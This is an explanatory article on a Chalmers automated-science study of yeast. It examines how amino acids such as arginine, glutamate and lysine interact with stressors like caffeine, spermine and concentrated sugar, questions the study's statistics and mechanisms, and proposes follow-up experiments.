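The interaction is the gap between the last two rows. Arginine alone barely slowed the yeast, but arginine and caffeine together left growth at about a third of the level expected from their separate effects.

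The software estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It drew wells at random from the real set, allowing repeats, and fitted the model again. It did this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the estimates formed the confidence interval. The p-value depends on how often the estimates fell on the other side of zero. For the interaction between arginine and caffeine, p was below 0.001. This method works well with skewed data, but it resamples wells from only one plate, so the p-value does not reflect differences between plates or days.

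### How far to trust "per mM"

The experiment could hardly test whether the decline is steady, as the figure of −19.0% per mM suggests, because the plate had only three levels of arginine: none, 0.1 mM and 5 mM. At 0.1 mM, the model predicts that caffeine-treated yeast would reach 45.5% of untreated growth, compared with 46.6% without arginine. That difference would be too small to distinguish from the variation between wells.

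Almost all the information therefore comes from comparing 5 mM arginine with little or none. The model would spread the damage evenly across that range even if the first 1 mM caused most of it, or if there was none until 3 mM. Its estimate of the total effect at 5 mM is close to what the group measured, but its estimate at 1 or 2 mM is a guess that relies on each added mM having the same effect.

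The units also make it easy to misread the negative control, alanine. Brunnsåker and colleagues give the interaction with caffeine as −31.6% at 5 mM for alanine and −19.0% per mM for arginine, which works out to −65% at 5 mM, about twice alanine's. The group counted this as a specific effect. Arginine's effect was stronger, but alanine also made caffeine more harmful (p < 0.01), so some of arginine's effect may be one that many amino acids share. The main text gives a p-value for each interaction but not for the difference between them.

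Multiplying the separate effects is a convention. Adding the expected losses instead, 53% for caffeine and 12% for arginine, would give an expected growth of 35% of normal, compared with 41% under the group's rule. The observed growth of 14% is far below both, so the choice makes little difference here.

The group's model can give a small interaction between two chemicals when there is none. Suppose yeast grows exponentially throughout the experiment and would normally multiply about 148-fold. One chemical reduces its growth rate to 80% of normal, another to 90%, and both together to 72%, as expected if their effects on growth rate are independent. The area under the growth curve (AUC) would be 45% of normal with the first chemical and 67% with the second, so the model would predict 30.5% with both. The actual AUC would be 33.5%, and the model would give a positive interaction of 10% although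 neither chemical had altered the effect of the other. Real cultures slow down as they run out of food, which changes the numbers, but small interactions still need more caution than large ones.

### When an interaction is not a rescue

A positive interaction does not mean that the supplement helps. To find out whether it does, stressed yeast with the supplement has to be compared with stressed yeast without it. Dividing one by the other cancels the stressor's own factor and leaves:

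growth with both ÷ growth with the stressor alone = (s × i)ᵈ

The supplement helps stressed cells only if s × i is greater than 1, meaning the interaction outweighs any harm the supplement does by itself. For arginine and caffeine, s × i is 0.975 × 0.81, or 0.79, so each mM of arginine reduces growth. With 5 mM of arginine, caffeine-treated yeast grows only 31% as much as it would with caffeine alone.

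The distinction matters when a toxic supplement has a positive interaction with a stressor. For example, a hypothetical stressor might halve yeast growth, and a supplement might reduce growth by 10% per mM but have a positive interaction of 7% per mM. At 5 mM, independent effects would leave growth at 30% of normal, and the interaction would raise it to 41%. The group's table of results would list this as an increase in resistance. But yeast with the stressor alone would reach 50%, so a grower trying to save the culture would do better without the supplement.

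If the same supplement lowered growth by only 2% per mM, growth with both would reach 63%, and the yeast would be better off. With an interaction of 7% per mM, the supplement helps stressed yeast only if it lowers growth by less than about 6.5% per mM on its own, because 1 ÷ 1.07 is 0.935. A supplement can also help stressed yeast when the interaction is negative. If it raises growth by 20% on its own and the interaction is −10%, stressed yeast still grow 8% more, though they gain less than unstressed yeast do.

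A p-value for the interaction doesn't show whether a supplement rescues yeast, because it comes from a test of whether i differs from 1, not whether s × i exceeds 1. The bootstrap could test the second condition with little extra work. Each of the 5,000 repetitions produces both factors, so the software would only need to multiply them and count how often the product exceeds 1.

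## Do arginine and glutamate make yeast more sensitive to caffeine and spermine?

In the Chalmers experiments, both amino acids made yeast more sensitive. Arginine also built up inside the cells, as hypothesis 1 required. Glutamate had a smaller effect on growth and did not build up, so Brunnsåker and colleagues describe hypothesis 2 as only "partially consistent" with the data.

Compounding the per-mM figures up to the dose of the negative control, which was alanine in both experiments, makes the interactions comparable:

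| Pair | Interaction per mM | Interaction at the control's dose | Alanine's interaction at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine and caffeine | −19.0% (p < 0.001) | −65% at 5 mM | −31.6% (p < 0.01) |
| Glutamate and spermine | −4.6% (p < 0.01) | −38% at 10 mM | +45.5% (p < 0.05) |

Arginine's effect with caffeine is only partly specific to arginine. If every amino acid worsened caffeine's effect as much as alanine did, arginine's own contribution would be a loss of about 49% instead of 65% (0.35 / 0.68 ≈ 0.51).

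Alanine is also a poor chemical match for arginine. Arginine has four nitrogen atoms and a positive charge, while alanine has one nitrogen atom and no net charge. Extra nitrogen is unlikely to explain the result, because the medium already contained ammonium sulphate. But lysine would have been a stricter control, because it is positively charged and yeast stores it in the same compartment as arginine.

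Glutamate made spermine more harmful while alanine made it less harmful, so a general effect of adding any amino acid can't explain the result with glutamate. The evidence that the effect is specific to the amino acid is better for glutamate than for arginine, even though glutamate's interaction is smaller.

### How caffeine slows yeast

Caffeine's best-known target in yeast is TORC1 (target of rapamycin complex 1), a group of proteins that adjusts growth to the nutrient supply. Its core is a kinase, an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Saliba, Evangelinos and colleagues (2018) explain in *The yeast H+-ATPase Pma1 promotes Rag/Gtr-dependent TORC1 activation* that active TORC1 promotes protein production and growth. When nitrogen runs out, or when the drug rapamycin blocks TORC1, cells make less protein, recycle some of their own parts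 and become more resistant to stress.

Much of the evidence about caffeine comes from *Caffeine targets TOR complex I and provides evidence for a regulatory link*, by Reinke, Chen and colleagues (2006). They found that yeast became hypersensitive to caffeine when it lacked components specific to TORC1, but not when it lacked those specific to a related complex, TORC2. Caffeine and rapamycin also had very similar effects on which genes the cells used.

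Mutations in the kinase Tor1 also suggest that caffeine acts on it. In *An mTOR inhibitor discovery system using drug-sensitized yeast*, 10 mM caffeine slowed the growth of ordinary yeast and slowed yeast without Tor1 even more, but yeast with a single amino acid change in Tor1 was resistant. Caffeine probably binds directly to Tor1 and competes with ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, according to the review *Crosstalk between the mTOR and DNA Damage Response Pathways in Fission Yeast*.

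Caffeine has other targets too. The review *Pleiotropic Effects of Caffeine Leading to Chromosome Instability and Cytotoxicity* describes it as a relatively unselective compound that interferes with several enzymes and resembles adenosine, a component of ATP. Yeast with defects in the system that maintains the cell wall is also sensitive to caffeine.

Yeast can also become tolerant to caffeine by changing how it handles drugs in general. *Experimental evolution of Saccharomyces cerevisiae for caffeine tolerance* describes yeast populations that high school students evolved in caffeine and university laboratories then studied. Mutations in three genes that act downstream of TORC1 contributed to tolerance. Several populations also had mutations in PDR5, the gene for a pump that expels many drugs, or in PDR1, which controls such pumps. Arginine could therefore make caffeine more harmful by causing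 more of it to stay in the cell, without affecting TORC1.

### Does TORC1 explain the effect of arginine?

Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the interaction probably works through TORC1, because caffeine inhibits the complex and arginine is "tightly linked" to its activity. They measured growth and metabolites, but not TORC1 activity. Another problem is that arginine activates TORC1 in the most direct experiments, which should make caffeine less harmful.

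Saliba and colleagues grew yeast on proline, a poor nitrogen source that leaves TORC1 only moderately active, then added 0.5 mM arginine. Within minutes, phosphate increased on Sch9 and Npr1, two proteins that reflect TORC1 activity. The Npr1 response disappeared in yeast that lacked both Gap1 and Can1, the two proteins that import arginine under these conditions, but either importer alone was enough. Yeast that could not break arginine down also responded, so the signal did not depend on using arginine as food.

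They traced the signal to hydrogen ions, which enter the cell together with the amino acid. A pump called Pma1 pushes these ions back out, and when they replaced it with a plant version, the influx no longer activated TORC1. Beta-alanine, a close relative of alanine that yeast cannot use as a nitrogen source, also activated TORC1, so the mechanism isn't specific to arginine. If this were the main process in the Chalmers experiment, both arginine and alanine should have made caffeine less harmful, but both made it more harmful.

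But the two experiments differed in ways that could matter. In earlier work that Saliba and colleagues cite, most amino acids activated TORC1 only briefly, while good nitrogen sources such as glutamine and ammonium kept it active longer. The Chalmers medium contained ammonium from the start, so TORC1 was probably already active in the cultures without caffeine. A burst of activation lasting minutes may also have little effect on 20 hours of growth.

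To link arginine to TORC1, the Chalmers group cites *Saccharomyces cerevisiae adapted to grow in the presence of low-dose rapamycin* (Dikicioglu, Dereli Eke and colleagues, 2018). Dikicioglu and colleagues grew yeast for long periods with 2 nM rapamycin and found changes in its amino acid metabolism, especially in the genes for making arginine. This is evidence that blocking TORC1 with rapamycin affects arginine metabolism. But the proposed explanation requires added arginine to affect TORC1, and they tested neither added arginine nor caffeine.

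### Could caffeine make arginine toxic?

Alternatively, the arginine may have done the damage, and the caffeine may have made the cells more vulnerable to it. In *Growth Inhibition by Amino Acids in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Ruiz, van ’t Klooster and colleagues (2020) made yeast produce extra copies of individual amino acid importers, including Can1. These yeast grew worse when the medium contained only 0.5 to 5 mM of particular amino acids. From this and earlier results, they concluded that every amino acid found in proteins slows yeast growth if enough of it enters the cell.

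The Chalmers dose of arginine, 5 mM, was close to a harmful one. *Sugar-induced cell death (SICD) in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that yeast with arginine as its nitrogen source grew best at 5 mM, and that arginine was toxic at 10 mM and above. In the Chalmers medium, 5 mM lowered growth by about 12% even without caffeine.

Caffeine might increase the amount of arginine that enters the cell. Active TORC1 keeps Npr1 switched off, and without Npr1, cells shut down or remove several importers of nitrogen compounds. If caffeine blocked TORC1, Npr1 would become active and some of these importers might stay at the cell surface. But blocking TORC1 also makes cells remove many importers from the surface, so the net effect on arginine uptake is hard to predict. No experiment has shown that caffeine increases arginine uptake, but greater uptake through these importers would help explain why alanine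 was also harmful.

The Chalmers group has already published data that could test the idea. The group left the caffeine-treated cultures out of its check for intracellular accumulation, but anyone could compare arginine levels in cells given the same dose of arginine with and without caffeine. Much higher levels in the caffeine-treated cells would support the idea, while similar levels would count against it, although the samples were taken at the end of the experiment and could miss an early surge.

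### Testing the role of TORC1

A direct test would measure the phosphate on Sch9 in untreated yeast and in yeast given arginine, caffeine or both. TORC1 attaches this phosphate directly, according to the abstract of *Caffeine extends yeast lifespan by targeting TORC1* (2008). If arginine makes caffeine more harmful by lowering TORC1 activity further, Sch9 should carry less phosphate with both substances than with caffeine alone. The measurement should cover several hours as well as the first few minutes.

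Another test would be to use yeast with the caffeine-resistant form of Tor1, in which arginine should have much less effect if the interaction depends on caffeine blocking TORC1. Researchers could also replace caffeine with rapamycin, which blocks TORC1 specifically. If arginine made rapamycin more harmful too, that would support a role for TORC1, and if not, one of caffeine's other targets would become more likely.

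Strains without arginine importers could show whether arginine has to enter the cell to make caffeine more harmful. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of three permeases on arginine utilization in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, built seven strains that lack different combinations of Can1, Gap1 and a third importer, Alp1. The strain lacking all three grew poorly with arginine as its only nitrogen source, but it should grow on the ammonium in the Chalmers medium. If arginine still made caffeine more harmful in that strain, it would probably be acting from outside the cell, for instance by changing the acidity of the medium.

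### What happened with glutamate and spermine?

Hypothesis 2 came from a logic program that picks out strains with decreased resistance to spermine. Those strains tend to contain more glutamate, so the system predicted that extra glutamate would make normal yeast more sensitive to spermine. The robots could test this hypothesis as it stood, whereas the caffeine hypothesis had to be reversed first.

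The plate combined 1 mM spermine with 5 or 10 mM glutamate, according to the chart in Brunnsåker's thesis, and the control cultures received 10 mM alanine. The glutamate doses are better spaced than the arginine doses, one of which was tiny and the other fifty times larger. The figure of −4.6% per mM is therefore based on two substantial doses, and it amounts to −21% at 5 mM and −38% at 10 mM.

Glutamate alone slightly increased growth, but the increase was not statistically significant. To cancel its interaction with spermine, glutamate alone would have had to raise growth by about 4.8% per mM, or 60% at 10 mM. The group describes the increase as small, so the spermine-treated yeast very probably grew worse with glutamate. If glutamate alone raised growth by 1% per mM, spermine-treated yeast would have grown 31% less with 10 mM glutamate than without it.

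Glutamate levels inside the cells did not rise, even with 10 mM in the medium. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adding glutamate makes yeast more sensitive to spermine, but not that higher glutamate levels inside the cells are the cause. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a substance the cells make from glutamate. This is plausible, because glutamate supplies nitrogen for many other molecules and cells could use the extra glutamate as fast as it arrives. It's also possible that little glutamate entered the cells.

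Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding glutamate made with heavy isotopes of nitrogen or carbon, then using a mass spectrometer to detect whether the heavy atoms entered the cells and which molecules they ended up in. They could also test for the interaction in a strain without Dip5, a glutamate importer. If the interaction disappeared, glutamate would have to enter the cell to have its effect.

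The alanine cultures provide some unexpected support for the original hypothesis. Alanine significantly lowered glutamate levels inside the cells (p < 0.001) and also made them more resistant to spermine. This fits the pattern in the deletion strains, where more glutamate goes with less resistance. But alanine may have changed much else in the cells, and the group compared glutamate levels only in cultures without spermine. Alanine was also not a neutral control, since it altered glutamate levels, the subject of the experiment.

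### Why too much spermine is toxic

Spermine is a polyamine, a chain-like molecule with several positively charged nitrogen atoms. Polyamines bind to negatively charged molecules such as DNA and RNA, and cells need them to grow normally, but large amounts are harmful. In *Distinct polyamine effects on Candida albicans morphogenesis*, 2 mM spermine restored the growth of mutants of the yeast *Candida albicans* with defects in making polyamines, while 5 mM slowed every strain, including the normal one. The Chalmers group used 1 mM, but with a different species and in a medium without amino acids, so the doses are not directly comparable.

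Brewer's yeast takes up polyamines mainly through two importers, Dur3 and Sam3. A third protein, Agp2, resembles an importer but seems to act mostly by controlling the genes for the other two, according to *Agp2, a Member of the Yeast Amino Acid Permease Family*. The harm from polyamines depends heavily on how much the yeast takes up. Deleting the gene for Agp2 greatly reduces uptake and makes yeast more tolerant of them. *Genome-Wide Identification and Characterization of the Polyamine Uptake Transporter (Put) Gene Family* reports that adding either of two tomato importers to such tolerant yeast made it sensitive to 25 mM spermidine, a close relative of spermine.

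The amount of spermine inside the cells also depends on how much they export. The review *Polyamine Metabolism in Fungi with Emphasis on Phytopathogenic Species* reports that yeast has four polyamine exporters, Tpo1 to Tpo4, and that Tpo2 and Tpo3 are specific to spermine. Glutamate could make spermine more harmful by increasing its import or slowing its export, and alanine could do the opposite. The simplest check would be to measure spermine inside the cells with and without each amino acid. If glutamate acts through import, it should have little effect in yeast without Dur3 and Sam3, although that strain would probably need a higher dose of spermine.

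Acidity might also affect the result. The same review describes work on the fungus *Fusarium culmorum* in which polyamine uptake depended on pH. Glutamic acid lowers the pH of water and alanine barely changes it, so alanine can't control for this effect if the laboratory used the acid form of glutamate. Measuring the pH of the medium, or adding a buffer to keep it constant, would show whether acidity affected the result.

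### How glutamate and spermine are connected

Brunnsåker and colleagues point out that several reactions connect glutamate and spermine on the glutathione metabolism map in KEGG, a database of biochemical pathways. Glutathione protects cells from reactive chemicals, and cells make it from glutamate and two other amino acids. But KEGG's reference maps combine reactions from many species, so a connection on a map may not exist in yeast.

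Glutathione could plausibly affect how harmful spermine is to yeast. Cells can break spermine down into spermidine, which also produces hydrogen peroxide, a chemical that damages proteins and DNA. *Polyamines in aging and disease* describes these reactions, and brewer's yeast has an enzyme, Fms1, that breaks spermine down this way. Glutathione helps remove the peroxide. If extra glutamate allowed the cells to make more glutathione, it should therefore have protected them from spermine, but it made them more sensitive. The group mentions the connection but does not explain why glutamate would be harmful.

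Yeast also makes polyamines from glutamate, converting it into ornithine, then putrescine, spermidine and finally spermine. Extra glutamate might therefore make yeast more sensitive to spermine by adding to a polyamine supply that is already too large. But cells usually make fewer polyamines when they already have plenty, and the amount they could make from glutamate may be small compared with the spermine in the medium. Ornithine itself could also be harmful, since Ruiz and colleagues found that it slows growth when too much enters the cell.

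Deletion strains could distinguish these possibilities. Yeast without Fms1 should be less affected by glutamate if peroxide from spermine contributes to the effect. Yeast without Spe1, the enzyme that turns ornithine into putrescine, should be less affected if the cells are converting glutamate into more polyamines. The group's metabolite data might offer an early clue if the mass spectrometer reliably detected ornithine, glutathione or the polyamines.

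### Had anyone reported these interactions before?

There seems to be no earlier report that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast, or that glutamate does so with spermine. In the abstract, the group lists glutamate and spermine among its "novel interactions", but in the discussion it gives the pair as an example of "previously underexplored" ones. It also describes arginine and caffeine there as "previously uncharacterized". Researchers already knew a good deal about each substance separately, including caffeine's effect on TORC1 and the toxicity of spermine.

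Earlier experiments also showed that arginine can change how yeast responds to other harmful chemicals, but it helped the yeast in the cases most similar to this one. In *Protective Effects of Arginine on Saccharomyces cerevisiae Against Ethanol Stress*, 8% ethanol cut the density of a culture to 37% of normal after 24 hours. With 1.44 mM arginine as well, the density was 86% of normal. Arginine alone raised growth by 23%, so if the two effects were independent, the density with both chemicals would have been about 46% of normal. By the Chalmers group's rule, the difference between 46% and 86% is a positive interaction of about 89%, although this figure comes from a single density reading instead of the area under a growth curve.

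Arginine also helped a related yeast, *Candida glabrata*, cope with the antifungal drug flucytosine. *New Mechanisms of Flucytosine Resistance in C. glabrata* reports that the drug delayed growth by about 12 hours without arginine and about 8 hours with it, so arginine doesn't make yeast more vulnerable to harmful chemicals in general. For glutamate, the closest earlier report that the Chalmers group cites is about tolerance to formic acid, not spermine.

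## What happened with lysine, glutamine, proline and lithium?

Hypotheses 4 to 7 each paired an amino acid with a stressor, and none of the four predictions came true. Lysine helped yeast in a very concentrated sugar solution, although the system had predicted harm. Glutamine made acetic acid more harmful, although the system had predicted protection. The system had also predicted that arginine and proline would protect yeast from lithium and lactic acid, but they made little difference.

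The table shows what Brunnsåker and colleagues found. For each supplement with a clear effect, it also gives the total effect at the control's dose, calculated by compounding the effect per mM.

| Supplement and stressor | Predicted resistance | Interaction | Negative control | Supplement inside cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | −4.3% per mM (−36% at 10 mM) | Leucine: −36.9% at 10 mM | No significant rise |
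| 5: lysine, 30% sucrose | Lower | +8.9% per mM (+135% at 10 mM) | Valine: +22.5% at 10 mM | Rose |
| 6: arginine, 100 mM lithium chloride | Higher | Little effect | Alanine: −15.9% at 5 mM | Rose |
| 7: proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little effect | Alanine: −38.6% at 20 mM | Rose |

### Where the predictions broke down

Each prediction depends on the supplement building up inside the cells and on that build-up changing how well they cope with the stressor. Either step could fail. If the supplement doesn't build up, the experiment can't test whether a build-up would change resistance.

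The group found no buildup of glutamine in cells supplemented with it, but it sampled only at the end and could have missed an early rise. Lysine, arginine and proline did build up when supplemented. If they also built up in stressed cells, they must have failed to make those cells resistant. However, the group checked only unstressed cells, and cells poisoned with lithium may take up less arginine.

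Brunnsåker warns in the thesis that metabolite levels are volatile and hard to connect to a mechanism. Researchers who don't also measure gene activity or proteins can miss important signals inside the cell. The metabolite data can therefore help locate a failure in one step or the other but rarely explain it.

### Glutamine and acetic acid

In the databases, strains with decreased resistance to acetic acid tend to contain less glutamine. The robots tested whether extra glutamine would protect normal yeast, but it harmed the yeast instead (p < 0.05). Leucine, the negative control, did as much damage at the same dose (p < 0.01), so the experiment is weak evidence about glutamine in particular.

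Because glutamine did not build up significantly, Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a substance made from it lowered resistance. Their summary table has a plus sign for glutamine accumulation, but their discussion lists the glutamine hypothesis among those for which the accumulation step failed. The leucine result weakens their explanation, because leucine would have to lead to the same harmful substance or to another that happens to be equally harmful. It could lead to the same one, since yeast can use the nitrogen in leucine to make glutamate and then glutamine.

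Alternatively, importing any amino acid may burden yeast under acid stress. Acetic acid crosses the cell membrane and releases hydrogen ions inside, which the cell must use energy to pump out. Many amino acids enter the cell together with hydrogen ions, the process that Saliba and colleagues linked to TORC1, so both glutamine and leucine could bring in more. But this can't be true for all acids like acetic acid, because other amino acids made formic acid less harmful than expected. Researchers could test the idea by measuring the acidity inside cells given acetic acid with and without each amino acid.

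### Arginine and lithium

Lithium chloride cut growth by 84.6% (p < 0.001). The rule behind hypothesis 6 linked lithium sensitivity to low arginine, so the system predicted that extra arginine would restore some of the growth. Arginine built up inside unstressed cells at the higher dose (p < 0.05), but it had little effect on lithium resistance.

The severe dose of lithium left plenty of room for improvement, and the experiment detected the 15.9% interaction with alanine (p < 0.05), so a large benefit from arginine would probably have shown up. A milder dose would still be worth trying, because arginine might help moderately damaged cells but not cells that have almost stopped growing.

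The simplest explanation is that the missing genes separately cause the low arginine and the sensitivity to lithium. But alanine lowered arginine inside the cells (p < 0.05) and also made lithium more harmful. This fits the original hypothesis that less arginine leads to less resistance, which the robots did not test directly. Yeast might need a normal amount of arginine to cope with lithium but not benefit from more.

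However, alanine also made caffeine more harmful, and hypothesis 1 links less arginine to more caffeine resistance. If alanine lowered arginine in that experiment too, the same reasoning would count against hypothesis 1. Alanine probably has several effects on yeast, and the one that matters here may not involve arginine. A better test would use a strain that cannot make arginine. Researchers could feed it different small amounts of arginine to lower its arginine below normal, then see whether lithium became more harmful.

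### Proline and lactic acid

Strains with increased resistance to lactic acid tend to contain more proline, so the robots could test hypothesis 7 without changing it. The group's summary table shows a rise in proline inside the cells, but proline had no significant effect on how well the cells tolerated the acid. The main text doesn't give the size of the interaction or its confidence interval, so a small benefit is still possible.

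Alanine had a much clearer effect, −38.6% at 20 mM (p < 0.001). It is unclear from the paper whether this is alanine's interaction with lactic acid or its effect on growth by itself. If it is the effect by itself, it amounts to about 2.4% per mM, almost the same as the 2.5% reduction from arginine alone in the caffeine experiment, and the harm might come simply from the high dose. If it is an interaction, alanine made lactic acid more harmful, as it did caffeine and lithium.

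In both cases, the negative control affected the yeast more than the supplement did. Alanine also had significant effects with caffeine, spermine and lithium, despite its zero coefficients.

### What concentrated sugar does to yeast

Hypothesis 5 involved hyperosmotic stress, in which cells lose water because the solution around them contains more dissolved material than they do. A 30% sucrose solution, which contains 300 grams (about 0.88 moles) of table sugar per litre, draws water out of cells roughly as strongly as seawater does. Yeast encounters this stress in sweet bread dough and in the juice for icewine, a dessert wine made from frozen grapes.

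*The role of Stl1p in glycerol accumulation in osmotically stressed icewine yeast* describes how the cells shrink, then make and store glycerol to counteract the loss of water. They also import glycerol through a protein called Stl1, whose gene was 25 times as active in yeast fermenting icewine juice as in yeast fermenting diluted juice. Sensors in the membrane start the main response, which runs through a protein called Hog1. According to *The Saccharomyces cerevisiae Hot1p regulated gene YHR087W*, high concentrations of salt, glucose or the sugar alcohol sorbitol all trigger this response, so it doesn't depend on a particular chemical.

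The sucrose rule may have come from a screen in *Phenome data*, a collection from Japan's National Bioscience Database Center (NBDC). Researchers grew deletion strains in 30% sucrose for 20 hours and found 273 that were highly sensitive. All but four were also sensitive to salt or sorbitol, so most had trouble with osmotic stress in general rather than with sucrose itself.

If the rule did come from this screen, the growth medium could help explain the wrong prediction. The screen used YPD, a rich medium whose yeast extract and digested protein supply plenty of amino acids. Mülleder and colleagues measured lysine levels in yeast grown without amino acids. The rule would then combine sensitivity measured with lysine in the medium and lysine levels measured without it. If lysine in the medium protects yeast from sugar, every strain in the screen already had that protection, so comparing the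 strains could not reveal it.

The sensitive strains tended to contain more lysine, so the system predicted that lysine would do harm. But the high lysine might have been a response to whatever was wrong with those strains. Heart attacks are similarly more common among people who take heart medicine, because those people were already at higher risk.

### How much did lysine help?

Lysine had a much larger effect than valine, the negative control. At 10 mM, its interaction with sucrose would multiply growth by 2.35, compared with 1.225 for valine. Even if every amino acid helped as much as valine, lysine's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.9. The lysine figures assume that its highest dose was also 10 mM. This is likely, because the control's dose matched the highest supplement dose in the caffeine and spermine experiments.

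Brunnsåker and colleagues call this a "strong rescue effect". They are probably right, but the main text doesn't give lysine's effect on unstressed yeast, which is needed to confirm it. Lysine would leave the stressed yeast no better off only if it lowered the growth of unstressed yeast by about 8.2% per mM, or 57% at 10 mM. If it lowered growth by only 2.5% per mM, as arginine does, sugar-stressed yeast would grow about 82% more with 10 mM lysine than without it.

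Lysine levels inside unstressed cells rose at the highest dose (p < 0.05), so the accumulation step worked. In the resistance step, the effect was the opposite of what was predicted. An interaction that large in either direction would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), although all the cultures shared one plate.

The group measured growth by the cloudiness of the culture, which leaves some doubt about lysine's effect. Cloudiness depends on the size of the cells as well as their number, and osmotic stress shrinks them. If lysine made stressed cells swell back towards their normal size, it could change the reading without any extra growth. Counting the cells, or weighing them after drying, would show whether lysine affected growth.

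### Earlier research on lysine and stress

Brunnsåker and colleagues note that lysine-related genes become less active under high sugar, but that there is little evidence of a direct functional link. In *Production of acetic acid by Saccharomyces cerevisiae during icewine fermentations* (2005), Erasmus measured yeast gene activity in grape juice with 40% sugar. The activity of 589 genes changed more than twofold. Genes for making lysine and histidine became less active, as did those for making some components of DNA and RNA.

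Yeast can respond differently to other stresses. *High-temperature ethanol fermentation from pineapple waste hydrolysate* reports that LYS21, a gene for the first enzyme in lysine production, was more active in a heat-tolerant yeast strain during short periods of heat. Lower gene activity also doesn't show whether lysine helps or harms the cell. Sugar-stressed yeast might make less lysine because it grows slowly and needs less, or it might make too little and benefit from added lysine.

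More direct evidence comes from Markus Ralser's laboratory, which supplied the Chalmers group's amino acid data and yeast strains. According to the Francis Crick Institute's *Metabolic reprogramming through lysine harvesting strengthens microbial stress defences*, the laboratory discovered in 2019 that microbes protect themselves from stress through a process it called lysine harvesting. When lysine was available, yeast took up to a hundred times what it needed for growth. The laboratory did not see comparable uptake of other amino acids.

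The benefit comes from a molecule called NADPH, which carries electrons for many of the cell's reactions. Yeast uses NADPH to make lysine and to maintain its supply of protective glutathione. Cells that import lysine don't have to make it, so they can use the NADPH for glutathione instead. In the Ralser laboratory's experiments, these cells' glutathione rose sharply, their level of harmful oxygen compounds fell, and they tolerated oxidizing chemicals better.

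Yeast can make this saving automatically because lysine blocks the enzyme that starts lysine production, as Isogai, Matsushita and colleagues (2021) explain in *High-Level Production of Lysine in the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae by Rational Design*. In their test-tube experiments, 1 mM lysine halved the activity of one of yeast's two versions of the enzyme, and the other version is even more sensitive. They also cite evidence that lysine protects various organisms from freezing, oxidation, and heat combined with dryness.

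Brunnsåker and colleagues do not cite the work on lysine harvesting, although it was well known. In a *Nature* commentary, *A stress-coping strategy for yeast cells*, Nielsen (2019), whose affiliations included Chalmers, explained that taking up lysine makes yeast more tolerant of stress. A biologist who knew this research might well have predicted that lysine would help, so the finding about sucrose is less surprising than the system's prediction makes it look.

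### Could lysine harvesting explain the result?

The yeast's gene activity in icewine juice fits this explanation. The yeast that Erasmus studied cut back on lysine production and also increased the activity of genes in the pentose phosphate pathway, one of the cell's main sources of NADPH. Sugar-stressed yeast may therefore need more NADPH than usual, and if so, extra lysine would help by reducing that need.

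Valine might help a little for the same reason, since making it also uses NADPH. *Transcriptomic Identification of Core Regulatory Genes for Higher Alcohol Production* compared wine fermentations with 200, 240 and 280 grams of sugar per litre. In the late phase, the genes that responded to both higher concentrations included some for making valine and lysine. Valine may therefore have been a poor control for an experiment on sugar stress, although its effect was much smaller than lysine's.

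The main gap in this explanation is that the evidence for a benefit from lysine harvesting is strongest for oxidizing chemicals, but the Chalmers experiment used sugar. Lysine harvesting would explain the result only if oxidation contributes to the damage from 30% sucrose, which the group did not test.

There are at least two other explanations. Sugar-stressed yeast might produce too little lysine for its proteins, so an outside supply would make up the shortfall. Or the stored lysine might work somewhat like glycerol, adding dissolved material inside the cell and helping it hold water.

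Varying the lysine dose could separate these explanations. If the yeast lacked lysine for making proteins, a few tenths of a millimole per litre should be enough, which is roughly what laboratories give to strains that cannot make their own. Cells would need far more lysine to help them hold water. Arginine would also be a useful comparison because it has the same charge as lysine and is stored in the same compartment. If stored arginine protected yeast from sugar equally well, the benefit would probably come from holding water rather than from anything specific to lysine.

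To test for lysine harvesting, researchers could repeat the experiment in yeast without Spe1, the enzyme that starts polyamine production. Spe1 also converts lysine into a related molecule, cadaverine, and the Ralser laboratory found that harvesting depends on the polyamine pathway. If harvesting explains the protection, lysine should protect this strain much less. The Chalmers group could also check its existing metabolite data for extra glutathione and cadaverine, if its instrument detected them reliably.

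Replacing the sucrose with salt or sorbitol would show whether lysine protects yeast from osmotic stress in general. The Chalmers laboratory ran a similar automated experiment earlier, which Brunnsåker describes in the thesis. Inositol, a small molecule that yeast uses in its membranes, helped the cells grow in sodium chloride, and larger doses helped more. In that case, a computer model had predicted the benefit.

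## How did a wrong prediction about formic acid lead to aminoadipate?

The prediction in hypothesis 3 was also wrong. The system predicted that extra glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but the glutamate made the yeast more resistant. Software then searched the data from that experiment for other compounds whose levels correlated with growth in formic acid. Aminoadipate ranked highest among the compounds the laboratory had in stock, and it became the subject of hypothesis 8.

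The negative control protected the yeast far more than glutamate did, but the group names different amino acids as the control in different publications. If it was arginine, it may have protected the yeast simply by neutralizing the acid.

### How formic acid harms yeast

Formic acid is the simplest organic acid, with a single carbon atom. In water, some of its molecules lose a hydrogen ion and become formate, which has a negative charge. Formate does not easily cross the fatty membrane around a cell, but uncharged formic acid does.

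The inside of a healthy yeast cell is close to neutral, so nearly every molecule of formic acid that enters loses its hydrogen ion. As with acetic acid, the cell becomes more acidic unless it uses energy to pump the ions out. The rest of the molecule, formate, stays in the cell and blocks cytochrome c oxidase, the enzyme that passes electrons to oxygen at the end of respiration. Yeast has an enzyme that turns formate into carbon dioxide, but a large dose can overwhelm it.

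Yeast with plenty of glucose gets most of its energy from fermentation, which needs no oxygen, so blocked respiration may do little harm at first. Once the glucose runs out, yeast switches to respiring the ethanol it has made, which Gower calls a "metabolic rewiring event". By blocking respiration, formate could prevent the cells from using that ethanol. Blocked respiration would therefore matter more towards the end of a culture's growth, whereas acidification could slow it from the start.

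How much formic acid can enter the cell depends on the acidity of the medium:

uncharged fraction = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

Formic acid has a pKa of about 3.75, which is the pH at which half its molecules are uncharged. The Chalmers group used 10 mM. At pH 4.5, charged molecules outnumber uncharged ones by 10^0.75, or about 5.6 to 1, so 15% of the acid, or 1.5 mM, is uncharged. At pH 5.5, only 0.17 mM is uncharged. Because the uncharged form enters cells easily, raising the pH by one unit cuts the amount that can easily enter almost ninefold, even though the total in the medium stays the same.

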